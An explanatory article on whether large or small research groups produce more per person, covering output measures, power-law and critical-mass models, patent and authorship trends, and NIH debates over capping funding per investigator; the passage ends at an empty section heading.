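# Research group size and productivity in academic and industrial science

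## What counts as a research group and how its output is measured

A research group consists of a lead scientist and the students, postdoctoral researchers, technicians and other staff who work under them. Many scientists call it a lab. In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) surveyed 398 heads of groups in British biology departments and found that groups ranged from one person to 31, with a mean of 7.3.

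Since at least the 1970s, researchers have asked whether large groups produce more or less per person than small ones. The answer matters when dividing a research budget, because the same money can fund a few large groups or many small ones. Companies face the same question when they staff a development project, as do organisations that train people for AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

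### The people in a group

A principal investigator, or PI, heads an academic research group, raises its money and answers for its work. Companies and nonprofit institutes have people who do much the same job under other titles, so "research lead" here means anyone, including a PI, who sets the direction of other people's research. A lead's mentees are the students, postdocs, fellows and junior researchers whose research the lead directs.

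A PhD student works towards a thesis, usually on a question the PI proposed or approved, and needs frequent help at the start. A postdoc has a doctorate, holds a fixed-term post, runs projects with less supervision and often guides students day to day. Technicians run instruments, prepare materials and keep the lab working, but seldom choose the questions. Staff scientists hold longer-term posts because they have a skill the group always needs, such as statistics or microscopy. John Walsh of Georgia Tech, who studies how scientists organise their work, has observed that larger groups are more specialised and have more of these permanent staff. He has also warned that hiring and promotion systems built around a PI and graduate students may leave such people out.

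In the British survey, the average group had a PI, 3.0 PhD students, 2.1 postdocs, 0.5 technicians and 0.7 other staff, mostly research associates. PhD students and postdocs therefore made up about 70% of the group. The output of such a group depends heavily on how well the PI can direct people who are still in training.

### Research groups, paper teams and project teams

Studies of "team size" count different groups of people. Some count the research group, meaning a lead and everyone who works under them. Many count the paper team, meaning everyone listed as an author on one paper. Studies of industry usually count the project team, meaning the people a company assigns to one research or development project.

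A paper's author list leaves out most of the people in the research groups behind it. In *Women are credited less in science than men* (2022), Ross, Glennon and colleagues used payroll records from American universities to reconstruct 9,778 research teams, each consisting of a principal investigator and the people paid from that investigator's grants between 2013 and 2016. They checked which of the 128,859 people in these teams appeared as an author or inventor on any paper or patent published from 2014 to 2016.

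| Position | Share of all people | Named on at least one paper or patent |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 14.9% | 45.7% |
| Postdocs | 8.6% | 25.2% |
| Graduate students | 24.2% | 18.7% |
| Research staff | 35.4% | 8.6% |
| Undergraduates | 17.0% | 2.6% |
| Everyone | 100% | 17.0% |

The window is short, so a student whose first paper came out in 2018 counts as never named. Still, estimating the size of these groups from author lists would miss most of the workforce. Among graduate students, it would also miss women more often than men, since 15.0% of the women appeared on a document, compared with 21.4% of the men.

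A paper's team of authors can also be larger than a research group, since they may come from several labs. Papers in the British biology survey had an average of 9.3 authors, two more than the number of people in the average group.

Project teams differ from both in how they form and what they produce. A company picks the members, can reassign them when priorities change, and may want a product or process that will never appear in a journal. Katz (1980), in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance*, compared 50 such groups by the average time their members had worked together. That variable makes sense in a company, where engineers can stay on one project for years, but it means something different in a university lab, where students leave when they graduate and the PI stays.

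For these reasons, a finding about one unit does not carry over to another. The number of authors on a paper can differ widely from the size of a PI's lab, since a PI with twelve people may publish in teams of three and a PI with one student may sign papers with forty others. If papers with more authors attract more citations, a PI could act on that by collaborating with the lab next door, without hiring anyone. The finding would give no reason to double the number of students under one supervisor, because it contains no information about supervision.

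Lee, Walsh and Wang (2014), in *Creativity in scientific teams*, got different results from two measures of team size in the same dataset. They surveyed American scientists about the projects behind 1,493 papers and scored each paper's novelty by how unusual its combinations of cited journals were. When they measured team size by the number of authors, novelty rose up to about seven authors and then declined. When they also counted project members who were not authors, such as technicians and students, they could no longer detect the decline. The peak at seven therefore applies to the number of authors on a paper and does not show the best size for a lab, which the study did not measure.

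Findings about size also depend on whether a study compares research groups or whole universities. Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues (2017), in *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, reviewed 51 studies of scale and sorted them by unit of analysis. Among studies of research teams that reached a single conclusion, three found diminishing returns to size, three found increasing returns and three found constant returns. Among studies of universities and institutes, nine found increasing returns and three found diminishing returns. Both patterns can hold at once, because a university with hundreds of small labs can share expensive equipment and a legal office among them, and so gain from its size without any one lab being large.

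Authors do not always distinguish between the units. *The Science and Practice of Team Science*, a 2025 report by the National Academies in the United States, counts technicians, support staff, students and even participating members of the public as team members, and criticizes the field's inconsistent use of terms. *A simple, generalizable method for measuring individual research productivity* uses "research group" for a hypothetical department of 40 people with three subgroups of 13, each with its own leader. Most of the British biologists would have used the phrase for one of the subgroups. *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* reports results for "research group size" in terms of additional authors, so its groups look more like paper teams.

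### The usual measures of output

The most common measure of output is the number of papers, which Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues found in 26 of the 51 studies they reviewed. It is easy to collect, but it mixes a group's own work with its collaborations, because a paper from four labs counts once for each of the four PIs. The British biologists averaged 22.0 papers each over five years, and much of that work was presumably done in other people's labs.

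To measure a group's own work more closely, Cook and colleagues also made a count limited to papers on which the PI was first or last author, the positions where a project's lead PI traditionally appears in biology. That left 11.6 papers per PI, about half of the full count. This method doesn't suit fields that list authors alphabetically, because an author's position there doesn't show who led the work.

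Researchers measure a paper's influence by its citations, the number of times later papers refer to it. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so Cook and colleagues divided each paper's count by the years since publication. A harder problem is that having more authors can raise the count without improving the science. Lee and colleagues point out that extra authors bring more self-citations, more colleagues who know of the work and more conference talks about it.

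Citations also agree poorly with expert judgement for small groups. *Absolute and specific measures of research group excellence* (2012) compared citation scores for British research groups with the grades that expert panels gave them in the Research Assessment Exercise, a national review of university research. The correlation was about 0.62 for large groups, 0.47 for medium-sized groups and negative for small groups. A study that relies on citations alone may therefore misjudge small groups more often than large ones.

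The journal impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year. Researchers use it as a quick guide to where a group manages to publish. Its weakness is that it doesn't measure the influence of individual papers. A few heavily cited articles can account for much of the average, so two papers in the same issue may differ greatly in influence.

Some studies instead measure a group's output by what becomes of its trainees. A common measure is academic survival, meaning whether a trainee stays in academic research, though each study uses its own criterion. The weakness of this measure is that most trainees leave, and it counts them as losses even if they go on to run a company's research laboratory. Cook and colleagues cite Royal Society figures from 2010 according to which 3.5% of British science PhDs gained a permanent academic post, 17% went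 into research outside universities and about 79.5% left research altogether.

Other measures include the disruption index, which scores how far a paper displaces the work it builds on. Eleven of the 51 studies in the review counted grant income as output, but this measure needs more caution because, as Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues observe, a grant is an input to research from society's point of view. A group that wins twice as much money has shown that it can persuade funders, but it may not produce twice as many findings.

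The choice of measure can reverse a result, so a claim that productivity rises with size is incomplete unless it specifies what was counted. The same review describes work by Adams and Griliches in which larger scale went with diminishing returns in publications but increasing returns in citations.

### Output per member and marginal output

Much of the confusion about group size comes from conflating output per member with marginal output. Output per member is a group's total output divided by the number of people in it, including the PI. Marginal output is the output that one more member adds. Output per member can fall even when the newest members contribute as much as earlier ones did.

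Take an invented lab whose PI, working alone, would publish eight papers in five years. Every person who joins adds exactly two more.

| People, PI included | Papers in five years | Papers per member | Papers added by the latest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.0 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 26 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 20 | 46 | 2.3 | 2 |

Output per member falls from 8.0 to 2.3 papers, although each added member still contributes two. The average drops because the PI's eight papers are spread over more people, not because members of the lab of 20 work less efficiently than those in the lab of five.

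The distinction matters for policy. Suppose two such labs, one of 15 people and one of five, publish 36 and 16 papers, for a total of 52. If a funder moves five people so that each lab has ten, each publishes 26 papers and the total stays the same, because marginal output is constant. Splitting the same 20 people into four labs of five would give 64 papers, but only because two more of the 20 would be PIs, who cost more and whom the funder would have to find. If marginal output fell with size instead, moving people from the large lab to the small one would raise the total without new PIs.

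*Absolute and specific measures of research group excellence* similarly distinguishes the Ringelmann effect, in which average productivity tends to fall as a group grows, from a fall in the rate at which a group's quality changes with its size.

### The power law

Many studies summarise the relation between size and output with a power law:

y = a·x^b

Here x is the number of people in the group, y is its output, a is the output of a group of one, and the exponent b describes how output changes with size. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x. This is a straight line with slope b on logarithmic axes, so researchers can estimate b by ordinary regression.

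If b equals 1, output rises in proportion to size. If b is below 1, output still rises, but less than in proportion, and economists speak of diminishing returns. If b is above 1, output rises more than in proportion. When a group doubles, its output grows by a factor of 2^b:

| Exponent b | Total output after doubling | Output per member after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as large | 29% lower |
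| 1 | 2 times as large | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times as large | 15% higher |

A scaling exponent applies only to the kind of unit it was measured on. *The Scalability, Efficiency and Complexity of Universities and Colleges* (2019) reports exponents above 1 for research spending and grant revenue in American public research universities. Those exponents describe money at whole universities, so they are not evidence that a lab of 20 publishes more than twice as much as a lab of 10.

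The power law is also limited because it fixes marginal output at b times output per member (strictly, for very small additions), so when one falls the other must fall too. The invented lab breaks that rule, yet a power law would still fit it passably. Its output grows from 16 papers to 26 as it doubles from five people to ten, an exponent of 0.70, and from 26 to 46 as it doubles again, an exponent of 0.82. Both exponents are below 1 even though every member adds the same two papers. Cook and colleagues, whose own exponent for papers was 0.57, note that a straight line starting above zero will look like diminishing returns on a logarithmic scale. An exponent below 1 is therefore good evidence that output per member falls, but only weak evidence about marginal output. It also doesn't show that size caused the difference, since better leads may attract more people (selection).

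Some people favour dividing researchers among a few leads with large groups, others favour many leads with small groups, and others think organisation matters more than size. They disagree about whether output per member or marginal output falls as groups grow, and about whether size raises output or productive leads attract more people. They also disagree about how many mentees a lead has time to supervise, what becomes of those mentees, and whether large teams do less original work.

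## The case for concentrating people in large groups

Supporters of large groups believe that the same scientist does more work, or better work, in a large group than in a small one. If they are right, a funder should put its scientists into a few large groups, because each newcomer also raises the output of the people already there. *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015) rejects the stronger forms of this view but reports that officials often hold it. Some officials want research money to go to a few large, elite universities, leaving the smaller ones to teach. The paper also cites Mark Harrison's work on the Soviet Union, where officials alternated between making research projects compete for funds and concentrating the funds to reach a "critical mass".

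### How a large group could help its members

An expensive microscope costs the same whether three people use it or thirty, and in a group of three it may stand idle for most of the week. A group also needs about 15 people to employ one technician full time, at the ratio found in the British biology survey. In smaller groups, students often have to run and repair the instruments themselves. Kenna and Berche suggest in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (2010) that members of larger groups may also have less teaching and administration.

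A large group can also cover more skills. Four biologists may have nobody who can write analysis software, so they wait for a collaborator or settle for a simpler analysis. A group of 20 people with several projects can keep a programmer or a statistician busy all year.

Members also teach one another. A new student can take a failed experiment to a postdoc who had the same trouble last year, and save the PI's time for questions that only the PI can answer. If older members do much of the teaching, the PI's hours limit the group less than they seem to, which weakens the usual objection that one person cannot supervise so many people.

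Large groups are also less likely to lose knowledge when someone leaves. A PI with one student at a time may lose a technique each time one graduates. In a group of eight students who each stay four years, two leave and two arrive each year, so newcomers join six people who already know how the lab works.

Finally, some projects are too large for any small group. Cohen (1991), in *Size, age and productivity of scientific and technical research groups*, gives the example of research that needs a particle accelerator, and companies that build large machine-learning models assign big teams to them for similar reasons. Output per member is a poor guide here, because four people working on a project that needs 40 would complete nothing. But this argument applies only to such projects, and Cohen adds that some theory and exploratory experiments may benefit from the attention of many small groups.

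### Growing knowledge and specialisation

The need for a range of skills may be increasing. Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower area and depend on other people for the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

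In Jones's model, an inventor's education costs

E = (b·D)^ε

where D is the depth of knowledge in the field, b is the breadth of it that the inventor masters, and ε is a positive number that sets how fast the cost rises. If D doubles and inventors spend no more on education, b has to halve. An invention that draws on as much of the field as before then needs twice as many people to cover it.

Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological categories. Among inventors who worked alone, the probability of changing fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade. Age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade.

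Jones also compared fields. To measure the depth of knowledge behind a patent, he counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had more inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. Yet inventors started at almost the same age in every field, about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. He suggests that people avoid a field that demands more years of study for the same income, so inventors in deep fields specialise more instead of studying longer.

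This is good evidence that inventors increasingly need one another, but much weaker evidence for large research groups, because the average patent still had fewer than three inventors and specialists can work together without working under the same leader.

### The growth of paper teams

Scientific papers show the same trend. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) analysed 2.1 million patents and 19.9 million papers, with the science and engineering papers going back to 1955. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over about 45 years, and team size grew in 170 of 171 subfields. Costly equipment cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of papers with more than one author also rose from 17.5% to 51.5% in the social sciences and from 19% to 57% in mathematics.

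They found that science and engineering papers with several authors received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Excluding self-citations typically reduced this advantage by only 5 to 10%. In the 1950s, the most heavily cited papers were more likely to come from solo authors, but by the end of the period a science and engineering paper with several authors was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

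Supporters of large groups can fairly cite this as evidence that solo work has declined relative to teamwork. But the main comparison is between one author and two or more, so it provides little evidence about whether 20 people do better than five. It also doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from the possibility that better scientists, or more promising projects, attract co-authors.

Part of the growth in the number of authors per paper came from collaboration between separate groups, not from larger labs. *Scientific teams and institutional collaborations*, which covers 2.4 million papers from 110 leading American universities, reports that the number of authors per paper rose by 50% between 1981 and 1999. In *Multi-university research teams*, Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008) examined 4.2 million papers and found that collaborations between universities were the fastest-growing kind of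 authorship.

### The claim of a threefold rise in output per member

Wallmark, Holmqvist and colleagues (1973) reported in *The increase in efficiency with size of research teams* that output per member rose exponentially with team size and was about three times as high in a team of 50 as in a team of one. This is equivalent to about 2.3% more output per member for each person added. If size caused the rise, 50 scientists working alone would triple their total output by forming one team.

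Wallmark and colleagues attributed the rise in productivity with group size about equally to a better research environment (services, equipment and contact with colleagues) and to better selection of productive members. A funder who merged existing teams could expect only the gain from the environment, because the people would be the same. Their preliminary work also suggested that the most important part of the environment was the influence of very productive members on the others. If so, a large team under an ordinary leader might gain little.

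The claim held up poorly when Cohen (1981) reanalyzed the data in *Publication rate as a function of laboratory size*. The data came from Wallmark and colleagues and covered research on the Gunn effect, an electrical oscillation in certain semiconductors. Wallmark and colleagues had treated each institution as one team, so all authors on the subject at IBM belonged to the same team, whether or not they worked together. They counted only people who had published, and they measured output by references to a team's papers, excluding the team's references to its own work.

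Cohen recalculated output per member for the 18 institutions and tested whether it rose with size. The correlation was 0.16 for a straight-line rise and 0.12 for an exponential one, and neither differed significantly from zero. Wallmark and colleagues had analysed a larger sample, but they did not publish the data or fully explain the method, so Cohen could not check that analysis. Cook and colleagues likewise conclude that the claim that output per member rises with size has limited statistical support.

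Eighteen data points are too few to rule out a moderate rise, since a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to pass the usual significance test. The published figures therefore don't disprove the claim, but they give little reason to believe it.

### The critical-mass model

Kenna and Berche offer a more careful argument, with a model borrowed from the physics of interacting particles. They begin with a group of N people who have no effect on one another. If each contributes a strength of a on average, the group's total strength S is aN, and its strength per head, which they call quality, is the same at every size. They then add a benefit b for every pair of members who interact. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so

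S = aN + b·N(N − 1)/2

and quality is

s = S/N = (a − b/2) + (b/2)·N

A group of five people contains ten pairs, or two per member, while a group of ten contains 45, or 4.5 per member. Quality therefore rises linearly with group size.

The rise cannot continue forever, because nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of colleagues. Kenna and Berche assume that a group splits into subgroups once it passes a size N_c. If α·N_c is the average size of a subgroup, there are M = N/(α·N_c) of them, and total strength becomes

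S = aN + b·N(α·N_c − 1)/2 + β·M(M − 1)/2

where β is the benefit from each pair of subgroups that interact. Each person now gains only from colleagues in the same subgroup, so the middle term no longer raises quality as the group grows. The last term still can, but only slightly when N_c is large. On a graph, quality climbs up to N_c and then continues along a flatter line.

Kenna and Berche call half of N_c the critical mass, N_k. Suppose, as an invented example, that quality is 10 + 2N up to an N_c of 12 and stays at 34 in larger groups. One more person then adds 28 to the total strength of a group of four, 48 to a group of nine and 34 to a group of 20. A group smaller than about six people, half of N_c, gains less from a newcomer than a group larger than 12 does, while a group between those sizes gains more.

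*Statistics of statisticians* (2011) describes groups below N_k as vulnerable and advises them to grow to that size. However, according to *The extensive nature of group quality* (2010), moving staff from a large group to one below critical mass helps the discipline only if enough of them move.

To estimate the thresholds, Kenna and Berche used the panels' grades from the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise. They weighted the grades as the English funding formula did:

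s = p4 + (3/7)·p3 + (1/7)·p2

Here p4 is the percentage of a group's work that the panel rated world-leading, p3 the percentage rated internationally excellent, and p2 the percentage rated internationally recognised. They plotted this score against the number of staff and fitted two straight lines that meet at N_c. The table combines their estimates of N_k with the rounded values of N_c that Berche and colleagues list.

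| Discipline | Critical mass, N_k | Size where the gain levels off, N_c |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Economics | 5.3 | 11 ± 3 |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 | 13 ± 2 |
| Biology | 10.4 | 21 ± 4 |
| Physics | 12.7 | 25 ± 5 |
| Chemistry | 18.1 | 36 ± 13 |
| Medical sciences | 20.4 | 41 ± 8 |
| Computer science | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 | 11 ± 5, 33 ± 9 or 49 ± 10 |

The model supports enlarging or merging very small groups, but not moving people from a group of 15 physicists to a group of 50. Kenna and Berche recommend favouring medium-sized groups, those between N_k and N_c, over large ones.

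The result is even less informative about how many people one PI should supervise, because a "group" here means the staff a university submitted in one subject, mostly permanent staff with some postdocs. A group of twenty-one biologists could be the heads of many separate labs. Berche and colleagues acknowledge that their definition fits poorly with systems such as the German one, where groups form around individual senior professors.

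The assessment scores are also an uncertain basis for the thresholds. Kenna and Berche assume that the scores are reliable, but a panel may rate a department more highly because it is large and well known. Universities also decided whom to submit and could free those people from teaching, a tactic the model cannot account for. But when Kenna and Berche checked the thresholds by applying the 2010 funding weights, the critical mass in applied mathematics moved only from 6.2 to 6.3.

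The fit varies widely between subjects. The fitted lines account for 74% of the variation in scores in applied mathematics but only 27.5% in the medical sciences. In chemistry, the slopes on either side of N_c do not differ significantly, so the data do not establish a bend. The computer science data had three possible thresholds, which Kenna and Berche attribute to a mixture of subfields. They left out engineering because they saw no clear pattern. Berche and colleagues concede that several citation analyses found no evidence of a critical mass in the traditional sense, a size below which good research is impossible.

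The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody measured the interactions that supposedly produce the gain. Scores could also rise with size because larger departments have better equipment or lighter teaching loads, or because strong departments can recruit more people. Kenna and Berche reject recruitment as the main cause. They argue that it would make quality and size rise together until quality reached its maximum, whereas the observed rise slows much earlier. But recruitment could also produce that slowdown if departments ran out of excellent people to hire.

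### What supporters need to show

Supporters of large groups have to show that an additional person adds more output in a large group than in a small one. Showing that large groups publish more in total isn't enough, because they have more people.

If good group leaders are scarce, concentrating people in large groups could make sense even when each added member contributes less than the one before. The tenth student of an excellent PI may add less than the third did, but it may still be better to place that student there than with someone who chooses poor problems. This argument requires evidence that leaders differ greatly and that a good one can still guide ten people.

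Supporters of large groups also have to show that the gain depends on belonging to one group, since small groups can share equipment and collaborate. They need to separate the effect of size from the effect of who joins. Groups at elite universities tend to be larger, and trainees of large groups who stay in academia often do well later, but both facts could reflect who joined those groups. The most convincing evidence would come from following the same group leaders as their groups grew and shrank.

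## The case for many small groups

Supporters of small groups argue that a group leader can think hard about only a few projects at a time. Past that point, they say, an extra person or dollar adds less than it would under another leader. They add that funders get more ideas tested by spreading money over more leaders. Most of this debate has taken place in American biomedical research, where scientists have pressed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) since the 1980s to limit how much one group leader can receive.

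### Alberts and the attention of a lead

The biochemist Bruce Alberts, later president of the US National Academy of Sciences, made the case in a two-page commentary, *Limits to growth* (Alberts, 1985). He argued that as a group grows, its leader spends more time on fundraising, accounts and job references and less on science, loses touch with the techniques in use, and becomes a worse judge of them. Alberts admitted that when he was overcommitted he had sometimes steered his own people towards obvious experiments because they gave him less to worry about. If he was right, a lab can keep publishing steadily while its projects become safer, and the loss will not show up in a count of papers.

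Alberts also chaired an NIH panel that reviewed grant applications, and he thought its criteria encouraged labs to grow. Reviewers asked whether a proposal overlapped with work already funded, and whether the applicant was competent and the work worthwhile. A PI with 15 people could meet these criteria and receive money for five more, although Alberts doubted that the new project would get the attention it needed to be outstanding. An ambitious PI could also turn every unexpected result into a separate application, which never overlapped with the original grant because nobody had planned the work.

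As a remedy, he proposed capping a PI's lab funding from all sources at the amount needed to support the research one investigator could follow day to day. He suggested $300,000 to $400,000 a year at 1985 costs, with exceptions for work that needed expensive reagents or animals.

### Independent choices of problem

More group leaders might be worth having even if a leader's attention were unlimited. Suppose, for illustration, that any promising line of research has a 5% chance of a breakthrough. Four leaders pursuing unrelated lines have an 18.5% chance of at least one breakthrough. A single leader who puts everyone on one line would have to raise its chance to 18.5% to do as well.

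Even when a large group pursues several lines of research, one person chooses or approves them all, so they are likely to share that person's mistakes. Peter Lawrence, a Cambridge biologist who kept his lab to three or four people, told Jump (*Small, medium or large*, 2012) that whole groups can back the wrong view together and ignore the evidence against it. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge limited groups to eight people because its director, Hugh Pelham, expected the best science from the highest density of independent thinkers. He accepted that postdocs could run parts of a large lab, but thought they were generally less able than the people he would hire as group leaders.

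In *A recipe for mediocrity and disaster, in five axioms* (2013), Henry Bourne, a pharmacologist at the University of California, San Francisco, blamed growth partly on the way institutions judge themselves. He observed that they rely on grant income and floor space because quality is harder to measure. He suspected that output per dollar and per scientist falls once a lab passes a certain size. At one very large institution, he met two scientists in the same building whose labs were doing the same experiment, but who did not know each other's names. That story counts against large institutions more than large groups, because two students under one PI would probably have discovered the duplication at a lab meeting.

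### What an extra dollar buys

The best-known figures come from Jeremy Berg, who directed the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of the NIH that funds much of its basic biology. He analysed nearly 3,000 researchers it supported. As he explained in *Another Look at Measuring the Scientific Output and Impact of NIGMS Grants* (2010), he took all of each investigator's NIH grants for the 2006 fiscal year, counted the papers linked to them from 2007 to mid-2010, and looked at the average impact factor of the journals. According to Jump, productivity levelled off at about $750,000 in annual funding and then fell slightly.

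The apparent peak on a graph of these results is thin evidence that another grant makes a rich lab less productive. In his post, Berg described a plateau and stressed that output varied widely at every level of funding. With so much variation, a few unproductive labs among the richest could cause a slight fall. Establishing a peak would take a statistical test comparing a curve that falls with one that only flattens.

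The case for small groups does not depend on productivity falling once funding passes a peak, since money that adds almost nothing in one lab could add something in another. Even so, Berg opposed a hard cap on funding per lab because some well-funded labs were impressively productive. He preferred to give special consideration to strong applicants with little or no other funding.

*Big science vs. little science* (Fortin and Currie 2013), one of the studies Bourne cited, examined university researchers in three disciplines funded by Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. It compared each researcher's funding with four measures of impact over four years: papers, citations, citations of the most cited paper, and the number of highly cited papers. Impact rose only weakly with funding, and generally at a decreasing rate, so researchers with large grants had less impact per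 dollar. Researchers who also had funding from the federal health research council were no more productive than those who did not. The study also found that researchers whose grants increased did not predictably gain in impact. This last result is the most useful here because it comes from following the same people as their funding changed.

Wayne Wahls, a biochemist at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, used two later NIH analyses to propose specific limits on funding. In the first, output per dollar tapered off above $300,000 a year in direct costs, which exclude the university's overheads. A first R01, the NIH's standard project grant, produced about five publications over its term, while the same money spent on an investigator's third R01 produced about one more. The second analysis covered all NIH-funded investigators and measured citations adjusted for field and age. The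 return on each added dollar was highest at about $400,000 in total costs, including overheads, and was 25 to 40% as high at $200,000 or $800,000.

Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, called $400,000 the "sweet spot". Strictly, it is the point where an additional dollar adds the most output. Just above it, each additional dollar adds less, but still more than the average so far, so average output per dollar keeps rising for a while. On these figures, the most efficient lab size is therefore somewhat above $400,000, though probably below $800,000.

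Berg's plateau seems much higher, at $750,000 in direct costs, or about $1.1 million in total costs at the ratio Wahls gives. But he was looking for a different point, where output stops rising. The two results are compatible if extra money starts to lose its effect at around $400,000 and has almost none by $1.1 million.

Wahls also accepted that a lab can have too little money, presumably because it then has too few people to keep its work going. He therefore proposed a floor of $200,000 as well as a ceiling of $800,000. He calculated that the two limits would have freed $4.22 billion in 2015, enough to give 10,542 more investigators $400,000 each. His argument favors funding many labs of modest size over dividing the budget into the smallest possible grants.

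### The NIH's attempts to set a limit

Proposals to limit grants have long met resistance. In 1990 NIGMS planned to protect small labs, and *NIH Research Grants*, a letter to the magazine *The Scientist*, mocked an opponent's claim that a limit of five grants and $500,000 "will destroy science".

NIGMS adopted closer scrutiny of applicants who already had more than $750,000 from all sources, rather than setting a cap. The whole NIH followed in 2012. Akst reported in *Review of NIH's Big Hitters* that it began in May with researchers who received at least $1.5 million a year in total, then changed the threshold in August to $1 million in direct costs. The extra review looked for overlap with the applicant's existing projects, which was only one of the two problems Alberts had raised. A PI with no time for another project could still get one by proposing something new.

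In May 2017 the NIH went further and announced the Grant Support Index, a point system that would have limited each investigator to the equivalent of three R01s. Francis Collins, its director, expected the plan to pay for about 1,600 new awards. The NIH dropped it five weeks later after heavy criticism. Kwon's *Proposed NIH Grant Cap Criticized* reported that the agency planned instead to set aside $1.1 billion over five years for early- and mid-career scientists whose applications had narrowly missed funding. More than 950 researchers signed a petition to bring the index back, according to Grant's *Researchers Petition to Bring Back Grant Caps*. Wahls also wanted a limit but considered this one too weak, because only about one in five investigators with more than $1 million a year held more than three grants, and the others could have kept all their funding.

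The NIH revived the idea in June 2026 with a simpler rule, a cap on the number of research project grants a PI can hold at once. NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) argued, as supporters of small groups do, that returns diminish as one person's funding grows and that PIs may be unable to oversee teams that become too large and complex. It also cited research on small teams and original work. The agency estimated what three possible caps would free up.

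| Grants allowed per PI | Money released | Share of research project funds | Additional grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

Few PIs would lose grants under the looser versions of the cap. In fiscal year 2025, 10.7% of PIs held three or more grants and 3.6% held four or more. Under the NIH's preferred transition, a PI above the cap would give up one grant each time another came up for renewal.

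Nearly 3,300 people and organisations responded to NIH's proposed cap on grants. The agency counted 40% against, 27% in favour and 32% with mixed views, but cautioned that these were not survey results (*What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*, 2026). About 750 respondents asked it to consider capping dollars instead of grants. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology backed a cap of three grants but wanted waivers for PIs who run shared resources such as biobanks (Cobb, *FASEB Supports NIH Research Project Grant Cap with Key Safeguards*, 2026). The Association of American Cancer Institutes warned of unintended consequences.

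As of October 2026 the cap remains a proposal. Since the deadline of 25 September 2025, the NIH has limited how many applications a PI can submit in a calendar year, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026). This rule doesn't limit how many grants a PI can hold. NIGMS considers a lab's other support when it sets budgets, and it approves large increases only in highly compelling cases.

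### Objections to spreading the money

Leaders of large groups reply that some research needs many people in one lab. Hans Clevers, a geneticist in Utrecht, told Jump that his 30 people applied many different techniques to one question, and that output per person would fall sharply if he halved the lab. He also put his own limit at 30, because a larger group would be too much work. John Reed, who had about 35 staff at a California institute, said that outside collaborators might not give his project the priority he would. Both men were judging their own successful labs, so their accounts show that large groups can work well, but not that they usually do. A funder can accept their objection and still limit the size of most labs, as Alberts proposed, by making exceptions.

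The supply of good PIs is a harder problem. Jump (2015) reported in *Chasing big bang for bucks might be poor use of cash* that Cook and colleagues, who favour many small groups, conceded that hiring more PIs would probably lower the average quality. But the new PIs would not have to be as good as the existing ones. If a third R01 adds one publication and a first R01 adds five, giving the third grant to a new PI instead raises the total as long as that PI produces more than one publication, a fifth of the usual output. Wahls adds that candidates are plentiful, since about 60,000 applicants received nothing over a five-year period.

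That calculation probably overstates the benefit of funding newcomers. Many of the 60,000 failed because reviewers preferred other proposals, and the university or another funder might have paid for some of the five publications credited to a first R01 anyway. A count of publications also treats a minor paper from a new lab as equal to an important one from an established lab. New labs are also fragile. In *The NIH is proposing a grant cap that could help some labs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the economist Donna Ginther says that a small lab is one cancelled grant away from closing, while a larger one can probably manage its resources and carry on.

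Critics can also object that funding is a poor measure of group size. Ginther points out that medical schools expect their scientists to pay much of their own salaries from grants, so a PI there may need several grants to support a modest group. Other labs get help that doesn't appear in their budgets. Sean Eddy, who studies genomes, moved from a university lab of 15 to one of six at Janelia Farm, a research campus that limits group size and provides central facilities. He told Jump that the level of expertise around him was about the same.

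These differences could flatten the curve of output against funding even if no PI were overstretched. Research on patients or large animals may yield fewer papers per dollar, and the labs that do it need bigger budgets. Wahls answers that returns still diminished when NIH analysts separated human from non-human research and when they looked only at elite investigators. That weakens the objection, though costs still vary widely within each category. A cap on the number of grants is an even cruder tool, because a PI with two large awards may employ more people than one with four small ones.

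### When moving people would raise output

The small-group view is right only if people who leave a large group produce more under their new leads than their old group loses. Lower output per member in large groups doesn't establish this, because each additional member may still add the same amount. The funding studies provide better evidence because they estimate how much an additional dollar adds to output, but their result applies to group size only if labs with more money also have more people and do comparable work.

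The right comparison is between the last few members of a productive lead's group and the first few members of a group whose lead would otherwise have had none. This is also narrower than comparing typical large and small labs. Few studies observe leads without a group, because there is no group to measure.

A cap on NIH funding per PI could supply the missing evidence. If the NIH phased it in at each renewal, the timing of a PI's cut would depend on the renewal date, and researchers could compare the same lab's output before and after. They could also follow the scientists who received the money to learn whether their new groups produced more than the capped labs had lost.

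## The case that organisation matters more than size

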